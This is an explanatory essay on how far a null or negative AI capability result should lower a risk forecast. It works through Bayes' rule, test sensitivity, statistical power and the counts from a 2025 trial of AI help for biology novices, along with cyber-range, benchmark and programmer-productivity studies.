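# How far one negative finding about AI capabilities should move a risk forecast

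## Negative findings, risk estimates and Bayes' rule

A negative capability finding is a study result in which an AI system failed at a task or gave people no detectable help with it. A risk estimate is the probability that a stated harm happens within a stated period, for instance that a human-caused disease outbreak kills at least 100,000 people in 2028. Forecasters who work on AI must often decide whether a newly published negative finding should lower their risk estimate and, if so, by how much.

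The best documented case concerns a 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that a panel's median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after its members learned that the trial had shown no significant benefit. Whether this cut of about a third was the right size depends on the kind of result the trial produced and on several quantities that no trial measures.

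### Four kinds of negative finding

Some negative findings come from trials that measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with other resources, such as the internet alone. The most common negative result is no statistically significant difference between the groups with and without AI, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced the observed gap. In the biology trial of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), 4 of 77 participants completed the core tasks with AI and 5 of 76 did so without it (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). A result like that is compatible with no effect, but in a small trial it may also be compatible with a sizeable one.

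Trials can also find the opposite of the expected effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI tools, although both they and outside experts had predicted a speedup. A slowdown is stronger evidence against a large speedup than a finding of no effect would be from a trial of the same size. However, this slowdown was measured only for those programmers and projects, with the tools of early 2025.

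Other findings come from testing the AI system on its own, where the most extreme negative result is zero successes in repeated attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them. In the tests behind AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the most difficult range the institute had built. The weight of such a result depends on the number of attempts, since a model that succeeds one time in ten will usually fail three times in a row.

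The remaining kind of negative finding is a low score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a collection of games without instructions or stated goals, on which humans scored 100% and the leading AI systems scored 0.26%. Such a score measures performance on the benchmark precisely, but nobody has established what score on a set of puzzle games would correspond to a given danger. A forecaster has to supply that connection before using the score to revise a risk forecast.

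### Three claims people draw from a failure

Whatever the kind of finding, people tend to draw one of three claims from it, and often slide between them without noticing:

- This system failed at this task under these conditions.
- AI of this date cannot do the task.
- AI will not do the task by the forecast date.

A sound study establishes the claim about the tested system more or less directly. The other two need further evidence.

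One system's failure on a test may not show what AI of that date could do. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. The model failed to complete it, but AISI cautioned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this does not necessarily show the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. AISI had also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). The model's performance on AISI's ranges was still improving as it approached the cap, so a higher cap might have produced a different result.

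Test conditions can greatly affect a model's score even when the task stays the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on that benchmark with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Someone who had seen only the standard result would have underestimated the model's ability by 37 points. Elicitation is evaluators' term for the prompting, tools, settings and practice used to get a system's best performance. A failure after weak elicitation supports only a weak claim about what AI of that date can do.

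METR (2025) also feared that readers would overgeneralize its slowdown result into a claim that AI tools are not capable or useful in general. This was a practical concern because METR had recently published research in which AI systems completed tasks that take humans one to two hours. The two results are consistent because a tool can complete many tasks unaided and still slow down an expert who knows the code better than the tool does.

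The step to the forecast date is longer because new systems arrive in the meantime. The technology news site The Decoder reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos later solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.26% to the figures above within nine months. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scoring changed after launch, partly to make the human baseline less sensitive to luck. The early and late scores are therefore not on quite the same scale, but it is hard to attribute such a large increase to the scoring change.

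After finding that AI slowed programmers down, METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. For programmers who had also taken part in the original trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The point estimate had changed sign, but the interval included no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the data an unreliable signal, chiefly because more programmers were declining to take part when it meant working without AI, which probably biased the estimated speedup downwards.

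These cases show that a claim about a tested system can stay true while the claim about the forecast date turns out false. They don't show how often this happens, because they are few and were chosen for being reversals.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and a probability of 1% is odds of 1/99. The forecaster starts with the odds held before the finding (the prior odds) and multiplies them by a single number to get the odds afterwards (the posterior odds):

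posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For a negative finding, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the capability exists, divided by its probability if the capability does not exist. A ratio of 1 means the finding was equally likely either way, so the forecaster should not change the forecast. The further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence that the capability does not exist.

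If the prior is 50% and the likelihood ratio is 0.5, a negative finding lowers the odds from 1 to 0.5. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, which here is 0.5 / 1.5, or about 33%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 50 of 100 AI systems have the capability, and a test detects it half the time and never gives a false positive. Then 25 capable systems and all 50 incapable ones fail the test, so a third of the systems that fail have the capability.

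With the same ratio and a prior of 1%, the odds fall from 1/99 to 1/198, and the probability falls to about 0.5%. The evidence is as strong as before, but the estimate drops by half a percentage point instead of seventeen. Changes in percentage points are therefore a poor guide to whether somebody has over-reacted to a study. Small probabilities are nearly equal to their odds, so a forecaster who starts with one can roughly multiply it by the likelihood ratio. A forecaster who starts out nearly certain that the capability exists lowers the estimate comparatively little.

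| Prior | After a ratio of 0.8 | After a ratio of 0.5 | After a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 47% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A forecaster with several findings can multiply the odds by each finding's likelihood ratio in turn, provided that the findings are independent given whether the model has the capability. Often they aren't. Two teams that test the same model with the same inadequate tools may both fail to find the capability for the same reason, and the second failure then adds little evidence.

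### Where forecasters get their probabilities

Bayes' rule requires a prior. One way to produce one is reference-class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster collects similar past cases (the reference class), finds how often the outcome occurred among them (the base rate), and starts from that figure before considering what is special about the present case. Choosing the class is difficult because a case can belong to several. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy belongs among failures on cyber ranges, failures by leading models at any task, and zero scores on newly built tests, and the base rate of later success may differ between them.

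Another source is superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the Good Judgment Project, which recruited many volunteers to predict world events and identified the most accurate. Researchers now often survey superforecasters alongside subject experts. A good record on resolved questions is some reason to trust a person's judgement, but it supports a forecast of 0.3% less directly, because several thousand such forecasts would have to resolve before anyone could reliably tell 0.3% from 0.1%.

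In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 20 cents, observers read the price as a probability of about 20%. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Exchanges record prices continuously, so anyone can compare the prices before and after a study came out. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users submit probabilities instead of trading contracts, earn points for accuracy, and see a combined community forecast.

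### What the forecaster needs to know

A forecaster needs four quantities to revise a risk estimate after a published failure. One is the test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects a capability the system has. If a system without the capability would almost certainly fail, the likelihood ratio of a failure is close to one minus the sensitivity. The ratio of 0.5 used above therefore corresponds to a test that detects an existing capability half the time.

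The age of the evidence and the forecast date matter together because they determine how long developers have to build more capable AI. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the biology trial, calls it a "snapshot" of mid-2025 AI. The trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared in February 2026, and the panel was forecasting the risk of an outbreak in 2028.

An invented example shows the effect of the delay. A forecaster thinks it 50% likely that current AI has some capability and, if it does not, 80% likely that a newer system will acquire it by the forecast date. The probability that AI has the capability by that date is then 90%. A fresh negative finding with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 cuts the probability for current AI from 50% to 33%, but the probability for the forecast date only from 90% to 87%. This calculation keeps the 80% fixed, but if the failure suggests that the task is harder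 than it had seemed, the forecaster may reasonably lower that figure too. Lowering it to 60% would bring the 87% down to 73%. Much of the disagreement over how to read a negative finding is probably about this figure, which the study does not measure.

The last quantity is how much the capability raises the risk of harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI had gained several specified capabilities. For illustration, the invented example can use those figures as the yearly risk without and with the capability. If the forecast date is too near for a new system to arrive, the negative finding lowers the risk estimate from 0.9% to 0.7%. If the date is far enough off for the 80% to apply, the same finding lowers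 it from 1.38% to 1.34%.

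## When a null result is evidence of absence

People who want to discount a negative finding often quote the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Its earliest known use in print was in 1895, in a dispute over whether glaciers or Danish pirates had brought certain foreign boulders to England. One writer objected that nobody had found the ridge of debris that so large a glacier would have left at its edge. The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied that even a missing ridge would not rule out an ice sheet, and quoted the maxim, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself used missing evidence to argue that the sea had not once risen as high over the land as some geologists supposed. He reasoned that such a sea should have left traces all over the country, and that the few people had reported could have had other causes.

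Bell's argument was reasonable because somebody would very probably have found the traces if the sea had left them. The same reasoning explains why a lack of sightings was better evidence of extinction for the dodo than for the coelacanth. John D. Cook (2011), an applied mathematician who dislikes the maxim because it confuses evidence with proof, points out that nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, which is overwhelming evidence that dodos are extinct. Scientists also thought the coelacanth was extinct, because they knew it only from fossils, until a fisherman caught one in 1938. A large flightless bird on an inhabited island is hard to miss, but few people fished at the depths where coelacanths live.

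### Why a null result must lower the probability

Suppose that a test of an AI system can end in only two ways, a success or a null result. If a success would raise the probability that the system has the capability, a null must lower it:

1. A success raises the probability only if capable systems are more likely to succeed than incapable ones: P(success | capable) > P(success | incapable).
2. Subtracting each side from 1 reverses the inequality: P(null | capable) < P(null | incapable). The likelihood ratio of a null is therefore below 1, and Bayes' rule lowers the odds.

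The maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if read literally. Any experiment with a chance of confirming a hypothesis must also have a chance of disconfirming it, which the philosopher Michael Strevens calls the "risk principle" in *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008).

The proof applies only if somebody has completed the test. Strevens's example is a fossil-hunting expedition, and he excludes cases where it has not yet returned or its truck broke down on the way. "There is no evidence that AI can do this" may mean that researchers looked and found nothing, or that nobody has looked. If nobody has looked, the forecast should not change.

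The proof also treats every outcome short of a success as a null result. A trial of AI assistance that narrowly misses statistical significance counts as a null, although its figures may be evidence for the capability. A forecaster who has the figures should use them instead of the label "null".

### How far a null result should lower it

A capable system fails the test with a probability of one minus the sensitivity. An incapable system fails it with a probability of one minus the false-positive rate, which is the chance of passing without the capability. The likelihood ratio of a null is therefore:

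(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate)

The last two columns of this table give the probability of the capability for a forecaster who started at 50% and used a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

| Sensitivity | Ratio of a null, no false positives | Ratio of a null, 5% false positives | Probability after a null | Probability after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 49% | 67% |
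| 50% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 34% | 91% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 10% | 95% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 95% |

The strength of a failed test as evidence depends almost entirely on the test's sensitivity, the rate at which capable systems pass. False positives matter much only when incapable systems often pass, as on a multiple-choice question with four options, where a guess is right a quarter of the time. If capable systems answer such a question correctly half the time, a wrong answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, compared with 0.5 if incapable systems never answered correctly.

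When a test's sensitivity is 10% or less, the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is nearly right. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober discusses biologists who test whether two species share an ancestor by looking for fossils of an intermediate form. Finding one favors common ancestry, so failing to find one must count against it. But few animals fossilize and expeditions find few of the fossils that exist, so the search would probably fail even if the species did share an ancestor. On Sober's reading, people who repeat the maxim are rounding a very small effect down to zero, which usually does no harm. The rounding matters more when failures accumulate. If an expedition has a 1% chance of finding an intermediate form that existed, one failure multiplies the odds that it existed by 0.99, but a hundred independent failures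 multiply them by 0.37.

The statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it shows no significant difference, because most such trials were too small to detect differences that would matter to patients. One trial compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. If the difference they were looking for was real, the trial had only a 5% chance of reaching significance. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

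In the formula, sensitivity is the trial's statistical power, which was 5%. At the conventional significance threshold, about 5% of trials also give a significant result when the treatments do not differ. The likelihood ratio of the null result is then 0.95/0.95, or 1, so it gave doctors no reason to change their minds about a difference of that size. A significant result would also have had a likelihood ratio of 1.

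Altman and Bland also describe trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of the 24 trials found a significant benefit, so doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment. A combined analysis of the trials found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Suppose that each trial had a 20% chance of reaching significance if the drugs worked and a 5% chance if they did not. The 19 nulls would cut the odds that the drugs worked by a factor of 26, but the five significant results would raise them by a factor of about 1,000. Together, the 24 results would favor the drugs by about 39 to 1.

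### Why one success can outweigh many failures

When OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people posted its mistakes online to show what it could not do. Gwern Branwen (2020), a writer on AI, replied that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Sampling here means having the model generate text. In the great majority of cases where GPT-3 seemed to fail, Branwen eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

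As a discussion on Gwern's website explains, a model can do a task if some prompt gets it to do the task. One success is therefore enough to establish the capability, while a failure rules out only the prompt that was tried. Gwern compares this to giving a child an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident and easy to fail on purpose. On one language benchmark, better prompting raised GPT-3's score from below chance to more than 70%.

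If a model cannot pass a test by accident, the test's false-positive rate is zero, and a pass raises the probability that the model has the capability to 100%, however low the test's sensitivity. Two forecasters who disagree about the sensitivity will therefore agree after a pass, but may disagree sharply after a failure. If both start at 50%, and one thinks the test had a 20% chance of detecting the capability while the other thinks it had a 90% chance, a failure lowers the first forecaster's probability to 44% and the second's to 9%.

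Strevens builds a defense of the maxim on this difference. Scientists can agree that a failed search counts against a hypothesis, but often not on how much, because that depends on disputed guesses about how likely the search was to succeed. On this view, the failure is a subjective reason for doubt, not scientific evidence. Strevens concedes that this is a rather extreme doctrine, since a failed search could then count as scientific evidence against a thing's existence only if it had covered every possibility.

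A forecaster who ignores a null result and leaves the estimate unchanged is still guessing at the test's sensitivity. They are assuming that capable systems were no more likely to pass than incapable ones. Writing down a sensitivity, even a rough one, is more useful because other people can then see which number they dispute.

The philosopher Matthew Brewer has a different reason for taking missing evidence seriously. He argues that geologists are right to treat it as evidence of absence because doing so gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That may be a good research policy, and AI evaluators could adopt it too, but it doesn't justify lowering a probability by more than the likelihood ratio allows.

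Repeated failures can add up to strong evidence. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of bringing out a capability that exists, ten failures in a row have a likelihood ratio of about 0.03. The evidence is weaker when the attempts share testers and tools. If there is a 20% chance that the testers' whole approach could never bring out the capability, ten failures have a ratio of about 0.22. More failures with that approach can't bring the ratio below 0.2, so a forecaster can go lower only after someone tries a different approach.

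### Conservation of expected evidence

Before a study comes out, a forecaster can work out where each possible result would lead. The average of those destinations, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the current estimate:

prior = P(success) × probability after a success + P(null) × probability after a null

According to *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, probability theory implies that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

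Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems have a capability, and that a test detects it half the time and gives a false positive 1% of the time. Then 50 of the 100 capable systems pass, along with 9 of the 900 incapable ones, so 85% of the 59 systems that pass have the capability. Of the 941 systems that fail, 50 have it, or 5.3%. A forecaster who starts at 10% should therefore expect a null result with 94% probability, and should lower the estimate by less than five percentage points if it occurs. A success would raise the estimate by 75 points. The two updated estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, must average to the original 10%.

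The rule limits how far a null result can lower a forecast, even if the forecaster doesn't know how sensitive the test is. If a forecaster gave the capability a 10% chance of existing and the study a 2% chance of finding it, the forecast cannot consistently fall below about 8% after a null, because a success could raise it to no more than 100%. The limit applies only if the forecaster thought the capability was more likely than a success.

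A forecast made before a study should equal the average of the forecasts that would follow each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose somebody puts a capability at 20%, expects a positive study with a probability of 25%, and would move to 50% if the study were positive. That person has to move to 10% after a null. If 20% still seems right after a null, the present estimate is too low, because the weighted average is 27.5%.

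An expected null can lower a forecast by only a few percentage points, but that can be a large proportion of a small estimate. With a prior of 1% and a test with 90% sensitivity and no false positives, a null is 99.1% likely and still cuts the estimate to about 0.1%. Expecting a null is therefore not enough reason to leave an estimate alone. If the forecaster expected it because the capability seemed unlikely, a sensitive test can still justify a large proportional cut, but a test that seemed too weak to detect anything can't.

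People tend to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will cut their risk estimates too much after a null result from an insensitive test and too little after one from a thorough test.

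A long record of forecasts can reveal some of these errors. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) proved that a Bayesian's expected movement in belief, suitably measured, equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. A forecaster whose estimate swings widely after every new study without becoming more certain is therefore probably overreacting, although their response to a single null result isn't enough to show this.

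### Misleading successes

One success outweighs many failures only if an incapable system would have been very unlikely to succeed. This condition fails when test answers leak into the training data. In the example with 1,000 systems, suppose that a fifth of them, capable and incapable alike, memorized the answers during training and always pass. Then 60 capable systems and about 187 incapable ones pass, so the probability that a passing system is capable falls from 85% to 24%.

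The probability that a system is capable, given that it failed, stays at 5.3%. Memorization turns the same fraction of failures into successes for capable and incapable systems, so the likelihood ratio of a null result does not change. When a leak is likely, a forecaster should therefore discount successes heavily but may not need to discount failures.

Selected demonstrations cause a similar problem. A system that gets a task right by luck 2% of the time has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts, and somebody who publishes only that attempt will seem to have shown a capability. It helps to know how many outputs the person discarded. Gwern reported reading 50 to 100 poems by GPT-2 to find one worth keeping, but only three to five by GPT-3. A reader who saw one good poem from each model could easily have missed this difference in reliability. For many kinds of harm, reliability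 matters as much as whether the system can do the task.

Critics also choose which results to share. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online forum post, wrote that people like to share good samples, but that critics like sharing bad ones even more. If a system succeeds 90% of the time, a critic who tries 20 prompts has an 88% chance of finding at least one failure to post. An incapable system would certainly produce one, so the posted failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.88 and should barely change anyone's estimate of the system's capability.

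The same commenter described how a critic could produce failures on demand. The critic sets the model to always give its most likely answer, then picks a prompt for which that answer is wrong. The model fails on every repetition, even if it would nearly always succeed with another setting, so repeating the test adds no evidence.

### Arguments from ignorance

Doctors accept that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects, provided that somebody has looked properly. This is an argument from ignorance, which logic textbooks have long listed as a fallacy. Their standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argued that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, with nothing wrong in their form. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006)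 attributes the ghost argument's weakness to people's low confidence in any test for ghosts and their prior belief that ghosts are unlikely.

The lack of a study showing that AI cannot help a novice build a weapon is not evidence either way about whether it can. Hardly any study could show that every prompt fails, even if every prompt did fail, so the lack of one is about equally likely whether or not AI has the capability. Some people who worry about AI still argue, much like the believer in ghosts, that AI probably can help because nobody has shown that it can't.

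A null can also be more convincing than a success. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) show in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* that, for somebody who starts at 50%, this happens when the test is better at passing capable systems than at failing incapable ones. They say the opposite is common for clinical and psychological tests. In the table above, the test fails 95% of incapable systems, so a success is more convincing at sensitivities of 10%, 50% and 90%. At 99% the null is more convincing, because it leaves a 1% chance that the system has the capability, whereas a success leaves a 5% chance that it does not.

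Hahn and colleagues also tested how people judge such arguments by asking 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate short dialogues from 0 to 10, on topics such as cloning and the privatization of public transport. Arguments for a positive conclusion averaged 4.5 and arguments for a negative one 4.3. The reliability of the source mattered far more, with averages of 5.6 for reliable sources and 3.2 for unreliable ones. The participants seem to have had roughly the right priorities, but we can't tell from their ratings whether they would have correctly estimated the strength of evidence from a null result.

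A null result is stronger evidence of absence when the search was more complete. A passenger who doesn't find Hatfield in the timetable for the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle can infer that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. Philosophers call this completeness epistemic closure, and Hahn and colleagues argue that it comes in degrees. Their example is a colleague who hasn't declined an invitation to a staff picnic. If everybody has replied, he is almost certainly coming, but if nobody has replied yet, the lack of a refusal is no evidence either way.

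Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, use the search for Vulcan as a case where a failed search supports the conclusion that the object does not exist. Astronomers had proposed Vulcan as a planet whose pull would explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Such a planet had to lie in a limited region near the Sun, which astronomers could search repeatedly, so the search came fairly close to being exhaustive. Testers of an AI system have no similarly limited set of prompts, tools and settings to work through. They can still estimate the sensitivity of their methods by trying them on a system known to have the capability. If a method often fails on that system, its failure on a new one deserves little weight.

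## What the statistics of one trial say about an effect

A trial's statistical power serves as its sensitivity and depends on the size of the effect. Researchers calculate power when they plan a trial, so a forecaster can often look it up. In the 2025 biology trial, the power calculated in planning turned out to be too high, and the counts of successes are more informative than the power.

### Design and main result of the biology trial

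Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 participants to work with the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block hazardous requests.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks. Three made up the core workflow, which used low-risk materials to model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but supplied no protocols, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

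The team registered the main outcome, success at all three core tasks, before the trial began. Four AI users (5.2%) and five internet users (6.6%) achieved it. These figures count the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

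The trial's P-value was 0.76, so if AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a result at least this good 76% of the time. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, this figure is not the probability that AI has no effect, because its calculation assumes that there is none. Halsey reports that around half of research papers wrongly present a non-significant result as showing no effect.

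### From power to a likelihood ratio

The planners assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the core workflow without AI and 40.4% with it. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large, they needed about 75 people in each group. The tasks were much harder than they expected. They assumed that 58.5% of the group with only the internet would complete one core task, but 18% did. For another core task, they assumed 42%, but the result was 12%.

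Hong and colleagues then recalculated the power using the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%. The power was about 36% to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it, so these ratios correspond to success rates with AI of about 12% and 17%. Statisticians often object to power calculations made after a trial, because a calculation based on the observed effect only restates the P-value. That objection doesn't apply here, because Hong and colleagues took only the internet group's success rate from the data and set the effect sizes independently.

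The planned effect was an odds ratio of about 2.9, so the team was looking for nearly the same odds ratio before and after. But because so few people succeeded, that ratio corresponded to a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 22, which is harder to detect.

*Null results in clinical trials* (Ciampi and Till, 1980) calculated a trial's likelihood ratio from its error rates. This is the same as using power as the sensitivity in the formula for a null result. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a forecaster who started at 50% would move as follows.

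| Effect compared with no effect | Power | Likelihood ratio of a null | Probability after a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio of 2 | 36% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Odds ratio of 3 | 73% | 0.28 | 22% |
| Planned effect, at planned power | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |

A reader who knew only the trial's plan would have divided the odds of the planned effect by nine or ten after a null result. The recalculated power justifies dividing the odds of an effect of nearly the same size by only about three and a half. The 5% false-positive rate is approximate, because the team's test tends to produce fewer false positives than that when successes are rare, but a rate of 2% would only change the 0.67 to 0.65.

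A trial has a different power for each size of effect, so the table can't give a single answer to "does AI help?" A forecaster has to decide which size matters before looking up the ratio. If that size is a doubling of the odds, a "not significant" result should lower a probability of 50% only to 40%. At these success rates, a trial would have needed about 440 people per group to have 90% power to detect a doubling. The actual trial cost $1.9 million, according to a 2026 essay for METR by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors.

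### What the counts add

Ciampi and Till note that a ratio of this kind depends entirely on the design of the experiment. A forecaster could have calculated it before the trial began, and it would be the same for every null result. With five completers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to reach significance, so any number from 0 to 12 would have been reported as "not significant".

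If 12 AI users had finished, they would have succeeded more than twice as often as internet users, and the counts would have favored a doubling of the odds over no effect by about four to one. The trial would still have been a null result, however, and a forecaster who considered only its statistical power would have lowered the probability of a benefit.

The actual counts point the other way, and a short calculation gives their strength. Nine people completed the workflow. If AI makes no difference, each of them is about equally likely to have come from either group, since the groups were nearly the same size. If AI multiplies the odds of completing by *r*, then about *r* completers come from the AI group for every one from the internet group, because completing is rare. Each completer is then an AI user with probability *r*/(1 + *r*) and an internet user with probability 1/(1 + *r*). The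 probability of four AI users and five internet users is proportional to *r*⁴/(1 + *r*)⁹. With no effect, *r* is 1 and this expression equals 1/512. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio ≈ 512 *r*⁴ / (1 + *r*)⁹

| True odds ratio | Ratio from "not significant" | Ratio from the counts | Probability after the counts, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | not reported | 0.68 | 40% |
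| 2 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 5 | not reported | 0.03 | 3% |

For a doubling or a tripling, the counts are clearly stronger evidence than the label. Halsey cites the statistician Richard Royall's proposal to call evidence favoring no effect moderately strong at 8 to 1 and strong at 32 to 1. The trial favors no effect over a fivefold increase in the odds by 31 to 1, just short of strong. It favors no effect over a tripling by 6 to 1, a little short of moderately strong, and over a doubling by 2.4 to 1, which is weak.

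These figures depend on the nine people who completed all the core tasks. Active Site warns in its own summary of the trial that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If two more AI users had finished, the ratio for a doubling would have been 0.74 instead of 0.42. Successes were also concentrated in a few participants. If success at one core task had been unrelated to success at the others, the separate success rates would have produced only one or two completers in each group, but the trial had four in one group and five in the other. The main outcome therefore depended largely on a handful of people who were good at all the tasks and were assigned to their groups at random.

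### Evidence against a large effect and for a small one

Few forecasters have a single effect size in mind. Imagine one who thinks it 50% likely that AI makes no difference and divides the other 50% equally among odds ratios of 1.5, 2, 3 and 5. Applying the ratios from the counts to each possibility gives these probabilities:

| True odds ratio | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
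| 1 (no effect) | 50% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 13% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 0.6% |

The probability that AI helps at all drops from 50% to 24%, but almost all of the loss falls on the larger effects. The smallest effect, an odds ratio of 1.5, becomes slightly more likely. The counts are more probable under no effect than under the smallest effect, but they are so improbable under the large effects that some of the probability those effects lose goes to the smallest one.

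Statisticians call a likelihood ratio averaged over several effect sizes in this way a Bayes factor, and here it is 0.32. A forecaster who expected only small effects would get a ratio much closer to 1 from the same nine completers. Two people can therefore read the trial correctly and still disagree about how much it lowers the probability that AI helps.

The rest of the trial's data suggests a small benefit. AI users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The gap was widest on the core task that most people completed, where 69% of AI users succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap on that task was significant, at 80% against 63%. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the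 team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave them 279 successes to analyze instead of nine completers. The model estimates an effect for each task but pulls the estimates toward one another, and it accounts for some participants being better at every task. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, given the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core workflow, it estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, compared with 0.79 from the raw counts.

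The two estimates for the core workflow differ because nine completers provide little evidence about a small effect. By the earlier calculation from the counts, they favor no effect over an odds ratio of 1.5 by only about 3 to 2, which the much larger number of successes at single tasks easily outweighs. Treating the model's interval for the core workflow as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives rough likelihood ratios, relative to no effect, of 1.2 for a success rate one and a half times as high, 0.5 for a doubling, and 0.03 for a tripling. The pooled data and the counts therefore both weigh against large effects, but the pooled data slightly favor the small one. A forecaster should use one set of ratios or the other, since multiplying them together would count the same nine people twice.

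The model also gave an 86% probability that AI raises the success rate at a typical task. The remaining 14% is the probability that AI lowers it, not that AI makes no difference, because the model gives no separate probability to an effect of exactly zero. The team chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than the outcome they registered. However, other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

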